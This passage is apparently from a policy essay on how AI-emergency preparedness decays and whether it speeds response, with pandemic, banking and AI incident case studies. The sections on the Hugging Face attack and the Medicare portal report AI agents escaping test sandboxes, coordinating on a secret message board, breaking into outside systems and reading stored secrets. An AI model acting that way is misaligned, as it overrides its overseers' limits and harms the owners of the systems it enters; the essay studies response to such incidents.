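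Skills fade gradually, but a security clearance stays valid until it lapses. An agency that clears all its reservists in the same month may have to renew all their clearances at once, so it would do better to stagger them.

Contact lists lose their value as people change jobs. If 20% of the people on a list do so each year, half of its entries will be wrong after about three years. An urgent request may have to pass through several people, and if it has to pass through five, the chance that all five entries are still right after one year is 33%.

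A reorganisation can make an entire contact list obsolete at once. In early 2020, US states requested stockpile supplies through contacts at the federal health department. On 19 March the White House put FEMA, the disaster agency, in charge instead. Communication between the states and the stockpile then broke down, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023).

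The contacts listed in an AI incident plan may also go out of date quickly. An American plan written in September 2026 could not have included the Super Intelligence Force or the Justice Department's task force, because neither existed yet.

### Written plans

Britain's War Books show that even an up-to-date plan can fail if the wrong people have to use it. The government maintained the books continuously from 1911. By 1939 every department had a manual with checklists, staff rosters and step-by-step instructions for jobs such as evacuation and rationing.

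Mason draws on the memoirs of Ronald Wells, a civil servant who joined the War Book committee in 1935. The planners had assumed that people who had never worked with the book could operate it if necessary, but Wells wrote that this proved "fallacious". Ministers also needed to understand how the measures depended on one another. For example, a minister ordering an evacuation might need trains that the army wanted for its soldiers.

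Wells's account is one official's recollection and gives no rate of decay. But if he was right, a plan loses value whenever someone who has practised it leaves, even if a clerk updates the text every month. Secrecy makes this worse because it limits who can practise. Mason expects officials to classify the new War Book as Secret or above. An AI plan would need at least an unclassified part for the night staff at developers and cloud providers, who would have to carry out much of it.

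The government abandoned the War Book in 2004, and the head of the armed forces confirmed on 10 April 2026 that it was writing a new one. Mason thinks starting again is harder than updating would have been. The government also needs new emergency powers and wartime institutions, and it has to respect human-rights laws and devolved governments that did not exist in 1939. Officials in 1939 also had the advantage of remembering the emergency powers of the First World War, while their successors have never used the emergency part of the Civil Contingencies Act.

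Parts of a plan can go out of date at different rates. Between 11 and 24 March 2020, the US stockpile shipped 90% of its pandemic supplies, including about 12 million N95 masks, using a distribution plan based on its influenza plan. The plan for what to buy was much more out of date. The interagency body that reviewed the stockpile did not meet from 2018 to 2020, so buyers relied on a review of the 2016 inventory and a strategy for 2017 and 2018.

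A newer review might not have changed much, though. The stockpile's advisers had recommended leaving masks to the commercial market because money was short, and they might have said the same in 2019. The HHS Office of Inspector General also found that officials had focused on influenza, as British officials had, and on chemical, biological and nuclear attacks.

### Computing power

A reserve of chips can lose most of its value relative to the leading AI supercomputers even if every chip still works. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines grew by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that continues, a fixed reserve that starts with 10% of the largest machine's performance will have 4% of the largest machine's performance a year later and 1.6% after two years.

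Keeping a reserve of computing hardware in step with the leading machines would be expensive. The hardware cost of those machines grew by a factor of 1.9 each year, and xAI's Colossus, the most powerful in March 2025, had about $7 billion of hardware. A reserve with a tenth as much would have cost about $700 million. At the same growth rate, staying at a tenth would require about $1.3 billion of hardware a year later and $2.5 billion after two years.

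Whether the government needs newer chips depends on the job. An old cluster can search a power company's logs as fast as it ever could, and it can still test a model of the size it was built for. It will perform poorly if the suspect model is much larger, or if defenders have to compete with an AI system running on newer chips. The government can avoid much of this problem by contracting for a share of whatever capacity a provider has at the time, rather than for specific chips.

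### Tests and playbooks

Tests of AI models can become obsolete even faster than chips. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best AI model scored about 0.5% on the test, which people can solve completely. By 3 September, OpenAI's newest model had scored 62.7% under the standard conditions, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how many hours a skilled person would need. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, and the strongest model METR had measured by May 2026 was already at that limit. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that a stricter version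 of METR's measure doubles about every four months.

At that rate, task length grows eightfold in a year. If a test's hardest task is eight times as long as today's models can manage, models would reach the test's ceiling in about a year. To last two years, the test would need tasks 64 times as long as today's models can manage. Such tasks are hard to write and to check, so storing a large set of tests for a future emergency makes little sense.

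Playbooks also go out of date. One written for an agent that can complete two-hour tasks might be used a year later on an agent that can complete 16-hour tasks and therefore needs much less human help. Other assumptions may be wrong too. A playbook for one misbehaving agent would have been little help when a group of OpenAI models set up a secret message board.

Some tests stay useful for longer. Engineers can keep using a test of whether a shutdown command works until they change the command or the system around it. An old test can also show whether a suspect model behaves differently from an earlier copy, even if both get top scores for ability.

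### Combining the half-lives

Suppose each component loses half its remaining usefulness in a fixed time h, so that after t years the share left is 2^(−t/h). If a response needs every component and the losses multiply, the half-life of the whole, H, follows from

1/H = 1/h₁ + 1/h₂ + 1/h₃ + …

The half-lives in this example are assumptions. The half-life for skills is within the range the studies suggest, and the one for AI tests is slightly longer than the four-month doubling time. The other two are guesses.

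| Component | Assumed half-life | Left after 3 months | Left after 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 years | 94% | 79% |
| Plans, clearances and contacts | 2 years | 92% | 71% |
| Emergency skills | 1 year | 84% | 50% |
| AI tests and playbooks | 6 months | 71% | 25% |
| Everything together | About 3 months | 51% | 7% |

A response team's overall usefulness declines faster than any one of its components. Three months after maintenance stops, the team has lost almost half its usefulness, though each component still looks to be in fairly good condition. An inspector who checked the components separately might miss the decline.

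By the same formula, maintaining the tests and playbooks helps more than maintaining the equipment. Doubling the half-life of the tests and playbooks from six months to a year would raise the combined half-life from 3.1 months to 4.2, while doubling that of the equipment from three years to six would raise it only to 3.3.

The three-month figure is probably too pessimistic for most real teams, because components can often substitute for one another. If officials have a 50% chance of getting a legal order in time and an independent 50% chance of persuading the cloud provider to close the account voluntarily, they have a 75% chance of stopping the servers, compared with 25% if they needed both. An experienced investigator can also manage with an old playbook. If only the worst component limits the team, the half-life is six months, which is the half-life of the tests.

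Multiplying the losses also assumes that the components fail independently. A reorganisation may ruin the contact list and the plan at the same time, so counting them as separate losses exaggerates the damage.

Not all losses follow a half-life curve, either. The ventilators became unusable when a contract lapsed, and skills seem to decline at a roughly constant rate, with no slowdown. People may also relearn an old skill faster than they first learned it, so a team with a day's warning could recover some of what it had lost. The model is more useful for deciding what to maintain first than for predicting how a team would perform on a particular date.

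### What maintenance costs

Four remedies are fairly well understood, though none has much evidence from AI.

| Remedy | Best use | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating stock | Masks, batteries, spare parts | Handling, if someone can use the old items | Follows from known shelf lives |
| Daily use | Technical skills, tests, contacts | Staff time, though the work has its own value | Good for skills, but mostly correlations |
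| Drills | Emergency skills and plans | Staff time and organisers | Good on decay, weaker on the best schedule |
| Renewable contracts | Repairs and computing power | Retainers, and some overlap between suppliers | The ventilator case, which is only one failure |

**Rotating stock** is cheapest when ordinary users need the same items. A government that stores 12 million masks with a five-year life could send 2.4 million to hospitals every year and replace them. The hospitals would have bought masks anyway, so the government would mostly pay for storage and transport. Rotation would not work for a nerve-agent antidote that nobody uses in a normal year.

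Without such users, replacement can use up the whole budget. If a stockpile has $100 million a year for supplies and everything in it lasts five years, it can maintain at most $500 million of stock. At that point it cannot add anything new without letting something else expire. The US stockpile faced this problem as its responsibilities grew and its budget stayed fairly flat. It also had to pay to replace products that another office had bought for it.

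**Daily use** has better evidence than most remedies. Tatel cites a study that found a correlation of 0.60 between how often doctors used a skill and how well they performed it. In another, only 5% of medical students could pass a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in those skills. The correlation doesn't prove that practice improved performance, since doctors may also choose the work they are good at. But together with the decay studies, it is another reason to give a permanent AI unit ordinary incidents to investigate.

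**Drills** are necessary for anything that ordinary work doesn't cover. The table below assumes that each drill fully restores the skill and that people then lose half of it in 6.5 months, which is the estimate for accuracy.

| Time between drills | Skill left before the next drill, with a constant half-life | Skill left, with a straight-line decline |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 28% | 8% |
| 6 months | 53% | 54% |
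| 3 months | 73% | 77% |

A yearly exercise could therefore leave a team's skills weak just before the next one. Two weeks of exercises a year for 100 reservists takes about as much staff time as four full-time jobs. Splitting those two weeks into four shorter exercises would keep skills fresher without adding staff time. However, it would require more travel, and the shorter sessions might not restore every skill.

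Practising in realistic conditions probably matters too. Arthur and colleagues found a loss of 0.94 when people were later tested in the same conditions as their training, and 2.07 when the conditions had changed. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only four results. Still, a team that expects to work inside a power company at night should sometimes practise there at night.

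A large exercise with several developers and ministries would take up a lot of senior people's time, but some drills, such as checking a phone list at 3 a.m., take very little time or money.

**Renewable contracts** should overlap, so that the new supplier starts before the old one stops. An extra month of maintenance would have been wasteful in a quiet year, but a five-month gap left 2,109 ventilators unusable. A compute contract could also require the supplier to replace old chips.

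### What lasts longer

Statutes such as the Civil Contingencies Act become outdated slowly. One written for AI may become outdated faster if it defines dangerous systems by a fixed amount of computing power. Legislators could let an official update the technical definition while keeping the limits on how emergency powers may be used.

Working relationships can also last for years, like those behind the COVID-19 computing consortium. But no one has measured how quickly trust fades, and it can disappear when two or three people leave. The US stockpile moved to a different part of the health department in October 2018. Two years later, the staff still did not fully understand each other's work, and stockpile employees had to stop during the pandemic to explain how they allocated supplies. Relationships would depend less on a few people if staff across organisations worked together, not just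 their directors.

A government with little money should therefore start with the law and the relationships, since it can pay for them once and keep much of the benefit for years. It should spend far less on stockpiling finished AI tests. Employing a few people to write new tests every month would cost more than storing old ones, but they could examine a model released last week.

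## Whether preparation makes the later response faster

Even a well-maintained response team is worth paying for only if it improves the response, and its supporters mostly promise a faster one. How much time it can save depends on which of the five stages it shortens. In the example below, which uses illustrative figures, a government has passed a law settling who may give orders, cleared its reservists and signed contracts for computing power, but has done nothing about detection.

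| Stage | Days without preparation | Days with preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 | 30 |
| Attribute | 4 | 4 |
| Authorise | 10 | 1 |
| Mobilise | 60 | 5 |
| Act | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 107 | 43 |

Preparation saves 64 days, or 60% of the total response time. It also makes detection much more important, because detection's share of the response time rises from 28% to 70%. Once a government has its laws and contracts in place, it should therefore work on detection next. Halving the detection time would cut the prepared response from 43 days to 28.

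Adding up the stages slightly exaggerates the benefit, because some can overlap. If reservists start preparing to travel while lawyers are settling the order, the unprepared response takes 97 days and the prepared one 42, so preparation saves 55 days instead of 64.

The days saved may also make no difference to the outcome. If an escaped model becomes impossible to contain on day 50, the prepared response succeeds and the unprepared one fails. But if it becomes impossible to contain on day 20, both fail, because nobody has noticed the escape by then.

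### Days saved in humanitarian aid

The best measurements of time saved come from humanitarian aid. Consultants from the Boston Consulting Group examined 49 preparedness investments by UNICEF and the UN's World Food Programme in Chad, Madagascar and Pakistan (UNICEF/WFP, 2015). The investments cost $5.6 million and included stocks of food, agreements with suppliers, staff training and a repaired airstrip. The consultants calculated that 93% of them would save time, ranging from 2 to 50 days.

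The consultants modelled these savings by estimating how long supplies would take to reach the last point under the agencies' control, with and without each investment. For example, a lorry might collect stockpiled supplies from a warehouse in the country, whereas an agency without a stockpile might have to order them abroad and fly them in. Some of the estimates used records of past operations.

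The method's assumption that the agencies could always find the goods on the world market was cautious, because it may make the unprepared response look faster than it would be. But the method also assumed that the aid would be equally good and reach the same number of people with or without preparation. This largely excluded plans that sent the wrong goods, so the finding that none of the investments slowed the response is weak evidence.

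Two later studies covered fewer investments.

| Study | Sample | Average time saved | Observed or modelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 49 investments in 3 countries | About 10 days | Modelled |
| 2017 | 35 more investments in 3 other countries | 14 days | Modelled |
| 2026 | 19 activities, some of them global | 25 days | Partly observed, but the unprepared response is an estimate |

WFP (2017) describes the first study's results as "proof of concept". In the latest study, *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study*, Meyer, Calo and Sen (2026) found that storing food near likely disaster areas cut response time by 65 days, and that a global system for buying and storing food in advance shortened procurement and delivery by about 100 days. Acting on forecasts, for instance by giving families cash before a flood, saved 59 days on average.

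The 2026 method compares a real emergency with an estimate of how it would have gone without the investment. Experts chose the no-investment scenario separately for each case. For one staging area, WFP calculated that each use saved 7 to 14 days, assuming that staff would otherwise have improvised their transport and storage. That assumption is plausible, but nobody observed how long improvising would have taken.

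Meyer and colleagues also say that the gains have grown by 11 days since the earlier studies. Their figures can't show that preparedness improved, because they examined different activities from the earlier studies and weighted them differently. They chose 19 of 60 listed activities, partly based on whether data and a realistic comparison were available, and they acknowledge that the selection was not random. They work for the agency whose programmes they assessed, so they had an interest in the result.

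Still, preparation almost certainly saves some time, because food already in the country arrives sooner than food on another continent. The closest equivalent in AI is a reservist who already has a security clearance and can therefore be mobilised sooner. The aid studies are much less informative about detection and attribution, because relief agencies rarely have to investigate whether a flood has happened or who caused it.

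### Testing for COVID-19 in two countries

South Korea is the usual example of a country that prepared and then moved quickly. A MERS outbreak there in 2015 infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then changed its rules so officials could approve diagnostic tests for emergency use without a full review.

Reuters' *How Korea trounced U.S. in race to test people for coronavirus* (2020) describes how officials used the new rules. On 27 January 2020, when South Korea had four confirmed cases, they met representatives of more than 20 medical companies at a railway station in Seoul and promised quick approval. They approved the first company's test a week later. Seven weeks after the meeting, the country had tested more than 290,000 people.

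The United States had a similar dormant power, which Congress had created in 2004. On 4 February 2020 regulators used it to authorise a test from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but many of the kits had a faulty component. The emergency declaration also meant that hospital and university laboratories now needed authorisation to use their own tests. Regulators relaxed that requirement on 29 February, 25 days after authorising the first test.

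South Korea and the United States both had the power to approve tests quickly. South Korean officials used theirs to bring in many suppliers, while the American rules at first left most of the country dependent on one supplier. An AI law could cause the same problem if it let only one government team examine a suspect model and that team's tools didn't work.

South Korea had other advantages, including a strong diagnostics industry and officials who remembered MERS. It was also lucky that in December 2019, according to Reuters, about two dozen health officials had rehearsed an outbreak in which a family fell ill with an unknown pneumonia after a trip to China. The case is good evidence that the emergency rules helped, but nobody can say how many of the days saved were due to the rules rather than the rehearsal, the companies or officials' memory of MERS.

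### Preparedness scores and pandemic deaths

Comparing many countries should help separate these influences. The Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and Johns Hopkins University published with the Economist Intelligence Unit in October 2019, scored 195 countries on their readiness for epidemics. It ranked the United States first and Britain second, and both then recorded large numbers of deaths from COVID-19.

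Early studies gave little evidence that preparation speeds up the response. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score for health preparedness are not correlated with countries' COVID-19 detection response time and mortality outcome* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) measured how many days passed before each country confirmed its first case. The amount of travel from China explained much of the difference between countries, while the preparedness scores explained very little. *Rethinking pandemic preparation* (Aitken, Chin and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores had a larger recorded burden of disease.

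A later study, *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19 excess mortality standardised for under-reporting and age structure* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023), found the opposite, that countries with higher scores had lower death rates. Some of the team had helped create the index, but their adjustments were reasonable. They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal years, and allowed for older populations.

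The first adjustment matters because countries record different shares of their COVID-19 deaths. Suppose a well-prepared country has 1,000 deaths per million people and records 90% of them, while a poorer, less prepared country has 1,500 and records 30%. Their official figures would be 900 and 450, so the better-prepared country would appear to have done twice as badly even though its real death rate was a third lower. Older people were also far more likely to die of the disease, and countries with high preparedness scores tend to have older populations.

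Adjusting for differences between countries doesn't settle the question, though. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) covered 177 countries and, after adjusting for age and several other differences, found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Countries with higher trust in government and in other people had fewer infections.

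These findings don't show that preparation is useless. The index measured countries' formal capacity, and a government can have a good laboratory system but use it late. The later study doesn't show that preparation saved time, because a lower death rate could come from better hospitals or earlier access to vaccines. A similar index for AI would have the same weakness, since a country could score well for having a safety institute, a reporting law and a national plan but still fail to read the first warning.

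### A British bill and an American bank plan

Legislation drafted before a crisis gives more direct evidence of whether preparation saves time. British officials had worked on a pandemic influenza bill after Exercise Cygnus, a 2016 rehearsal of a flu pandemic. In March 2020 they used it as the basis for the Coronavirus Bill. Ministers introduced that bill on 19 March, and it became law on 25 March.

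Much of the reusable material dealt with keeping services running while many staff were ill. For example, the Act let regulators quickly register retired nurses and doctors, and it simplified the paperwork for deaths. While the bill was going through Parliament, the government added eviction protection for tenants and a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers.

The Act was long and complicated, and officials could hardly have written all of it from scratch in six days. But ministers made England's main lockdown rules on 26 March under a public health law from 1984, not under the Act. The draft came from planning for influenza, which officials had not expected to stop from spreading, so it was most useful for coping with the disease.

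The government also introduced its furlough scheme quickly, though it had no prior plan for one. The scheme paid most of the wages of workers whose employers had no work for them. It was announced on 20 March and opened to claims a month later. However, the government could build on the detailed payroll data that employers already sent to the tax authority, much as the COVID-19 computing consortium could build on existing working relationships.

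In April 2008, two US Treasury officials, Neel Kashkari and Phillip Swagel, wrote a short plan called "Break the Glass". It mainly proposed that the government buy $500 billion of mortgage-related assets that banks could not sell. It also listed alternatives, including insuring the assets and putting money directly into the banks in exchange for shares.

The Treasury could not carry out the plan without Congress, which was unlikely to approve it before a crisis. Lehman Brothers, a large investment bank, failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page proposal that reused the idea of buying mortgage assets but raised the amount to $700 billion. The House rejected a longer version on 29 September, and the president signed an amended one on 3 October.

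On 14 October the Treasury announced that it would put up to $250 billion into banks in exchange for shares, and in November it dropped its plan to buy mortgage assets. It could make this change quickly because the final law also allowed it to buy other financial instruments if officials judged this necessary for financial stability.

The plan probably saved the Treasury some time in choosing and explaining its options. It did little to speed up authorisation, which took 13 days from the Treasury's proposal to the president's signature. The first measure officials used was one of their alternatives, so thinking through several options was more useful than perfecting the favourite. The case also counts somewhat against the narrow emergency laws that the Cato Institute wants, because the Treasury would have had to return to Congress if the law had permitted only the original plan. A legislature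 could reduce that problem by listing several permitted measures for an AI emergency.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 were too small to test a national emergency plan, but two of them have unusually detailed timelines. The better documented is the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while taking a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

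| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team sees an agent using a secret message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, but they let the test continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff take the compromised software service offline |
| 7 July | Cyber tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again through a different flaw |
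| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to start shutting down the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. They could do this before they knew of any link to Hugging Face because the machines and the agents belonged to OpenAI. The attack had ended six days earlier, so even a team that arrived within minutes of the alert would not have helped Hugging Face.

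The time to stop the test was 27 June, when staff investigated, two weeks before the break-in. They had an alert and the authority to give advice, but no clear rule that agents passing messages to each other meant an emergency. OpenAI is now writing triggers for this kind of behaviour and deciding who may pause or end a test. Both steps prepare for the authorisation stage and cost far less than a reserve of experts.

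An earlier stop might not have been enough, though. On 5 July staff took the compromised service offline within the day. They rebuilt it, blocked the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests two days later. But the managers in charge of the response did not grasp the importance of the message board, and the response dealt with the faulty software without addressing the behaviour of the agents using it. Agents reached the internet again about two days after the rebuilt service came online.

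OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. An earlier alert would not necessarily have led to an earlier response, because in June staff looked at an alert and carried on. The company is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert, but this wouldn't help if staff saw the alert and again decided to carry on.

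Outside confirmation of how OpenAI handled the incident is limited. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning, but their remit did not cover the company's handling of the incident. They found that the first agents discovered the main message board on the evening of 8 July and that activity peaked on 11 July, so a response on 9 July would have faced a much smaller group of agents.

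Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* cites a Wall Street Journal report that Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish. If those runs would have stopped anyway, Hugging Face's response may have done less to end the attack than the report suggests. The effect of a response is difficult to measure even when thousands of messages survive.

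### What a shared contact point could have added

Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack and that the company had analysed the intrusion largely with AI of its own. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, and OpenAI publicly identified its models as being behind the attack five days after the disclosure.

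OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. When the two companies compared findings on 20 July, they learned that the address of an OpenAI server had appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Some of the same stolen credentials were also on both companies' lists.

A permanent government unit that collected such clues and checked them with every developer might have made the connection on 16 or 17 July, three or four days before the attack was actually attributed. That would have been too late to protect Hugging Face, but it could still have helped OpenAI. On 19 July, agents using a different model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind, took control of more of OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets. Staff who had known about the attack two days earlier would have had a chance to remove the keys.

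Preparing computing capacity in advance might also have helped. Noqta, a technology site, reports that commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Staff then switched to an openly released model running on their own machines. If the report is right, a defender should install and test such a model beforehand. How much time this would have saved is unknown.

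### The Medicare portal

The Australian case had much longer delays. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not tell the government until 10 September, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the most complete timeline, which comes from official emails and messages released to parliament in November.

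| Period | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the break-in to OpenAI's internal record of it, 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Better monitoring by the developer |
| From that record to OpenAI's email to the government, 12 August to 10 September | 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office and the national cyber and AI bodies | 9 | A staffed contact point and a list of people to call |

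The last period is the only one the Australian government controlled, and it accounts for about 10% of the 92 days. OpenAI sent its email to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, uses for public tips about security flaws. Nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff spent the following days checking that the flaw was real. A contact point with a night shift could have removed most of the first delay and perhaps some of the second.

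A reporting deadline would have saved more time. Ortega's proposed 24-hour rule would have cut the 29 days to one, provided it covered internal tests and OpenAI recognised the event as reportable. OpenAI said it was validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is sensible, but a company can send a preliminary warning on the first day and correct it later.

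More than half of the delay passed before OpenAI detected the break-in, which it found only during a search through billions of past runs. OpenAI had recorded the break-in by 12 August, but staff may have noticed it somewhat earlier. An Australian response team could have shortened this period only if the portal's own monitoring had raised an alarm.

The delay seems to have done little practical harm. The agent had read statistics and internal file names, and Information Age quotes the deputy prime minister as saying the impact was relatively minor. But the flaw presumably stayed open for 83 days before anyone told the system's owner, and a criminal could also have found it.

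Nobody in either case waited for reservists, spare chips or emergency powers, but these could still be useful in an emergency as defined here. Neither incident was one, because the developer could switch off its own agents. If the agents had copied themselves to servers that OpenAI didn't control, mobilisation and legal authority could have become the slowest stages. The two cases are better evidence about the early stages, which every emergency has to go through.

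### When a plan costs time

A rehearsed plan that doesn't fit the crisis can also slow the response, because staff first have to discover that the plan is failing and then persuade others to abandon it.

In an illustrative case, a team without a plan takes 30 days to improvise a response. A team with a plan takes five days if the plan fits the crisis. If it doesn't, the team spends 20 days on the plan before giving up and then 30 days improvising, for a total of 50. The plan saves time on average only if it fits more than 44% of crises. If the team has to review the plan after five days and abandons it when it doesn't fit, that threshold falls to 17%.

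An early review therefore takes little effort and can make a plan safer. After the first day or two of an AI emergency, someone who did not write the plan could ask what evidence would show it was the wrong one. On 5 July, a reviewer at OpenAI might have asked why the agents had broken into the service, and whether they would try again after staff repaired it.

Speed can also do harm when officials make a mistake. If they suspend the wrong company's model within an hour, hospitals lose a tool they need and the model causing the incident keeps running. This would count as a success in a study that records only the time until officials act. The aid studies have a milder form of this problem, since they assume that both responses deliver equally good help.

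### A study that could separate the effects

Comparing prepared organisations with unprepared ones will not show the effect of preparation on response speed, because organisations that prepare probably also have more money, better managers and more experienced staff, and might have responded faster anyway. The most convincing solution is to assign preparation at random.

Researchers could recruit 48 organisations, such as cloud providers, grid operators, hospitals and public agencies, and divide them into four equal groups:

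- **No new preparation.** These organisations continue as before.
- **Agreements only.** They settle contacts, contracts and who may order a shutdown.
- **A rehearsed plan only.** They practise the response to one particular kind of AI incident.
- **Both.** They make the agreements and practise the plan.

Each organisation would face two unannounced drills a few months later, in random order. One would match the rehearsed plan, and the other would look similar at first but need a different response. The researchers would plant the first sign of each incident in the organisation's logs and start timing then, so that the total included the time taken to detect it. They would record when staff noticed the sign, identified the system, got permission, assembled a team and completed the response. Judges who didn't know which group an organisation belonged to would decide whether it had responded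 correctly.

This design would show whether agreements or practice saved more time, and at which stage. If the rehearsed plan made staff faster in the first drill but slower or more often wrong in the second, the researchers would have measured how much preparing for the wrong crisis harms the response. They could repeat the drills after a year to see how much of the benefit had faded, then offer everyone the full preparation. Promising this at the start would make it easier to recruit the groups that receive less at first.

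If response times typically vary between similar organisations by a factor of about two, a study of 42 organisations would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect if preparation halves the response time. Detecting a 20% reduction would take about 400 organisations, which is probably unrealistic. Rare mistakes, such as shutting down the wrong system, would also be hard to measure with only 42 organisations.

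Drills can't fully reproduce a real emergency. Officials don't risk losing an election over a drill, and a company that has agreed to take part may hand over its logs more readily than one that expects a lawsuit. Researchers would therefore also need times from real incidents. A permanent unit could time the same five stages in each case that developers report, starting from the first trace in the logs rather than from when someone noticed it. Researchers could then compare organisations that adopted a plan in different years, although this comparison would be less reliable than one that assigned plans at random.

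Such records are rare at present. The Australian dates became public because a senator asked for the documents.
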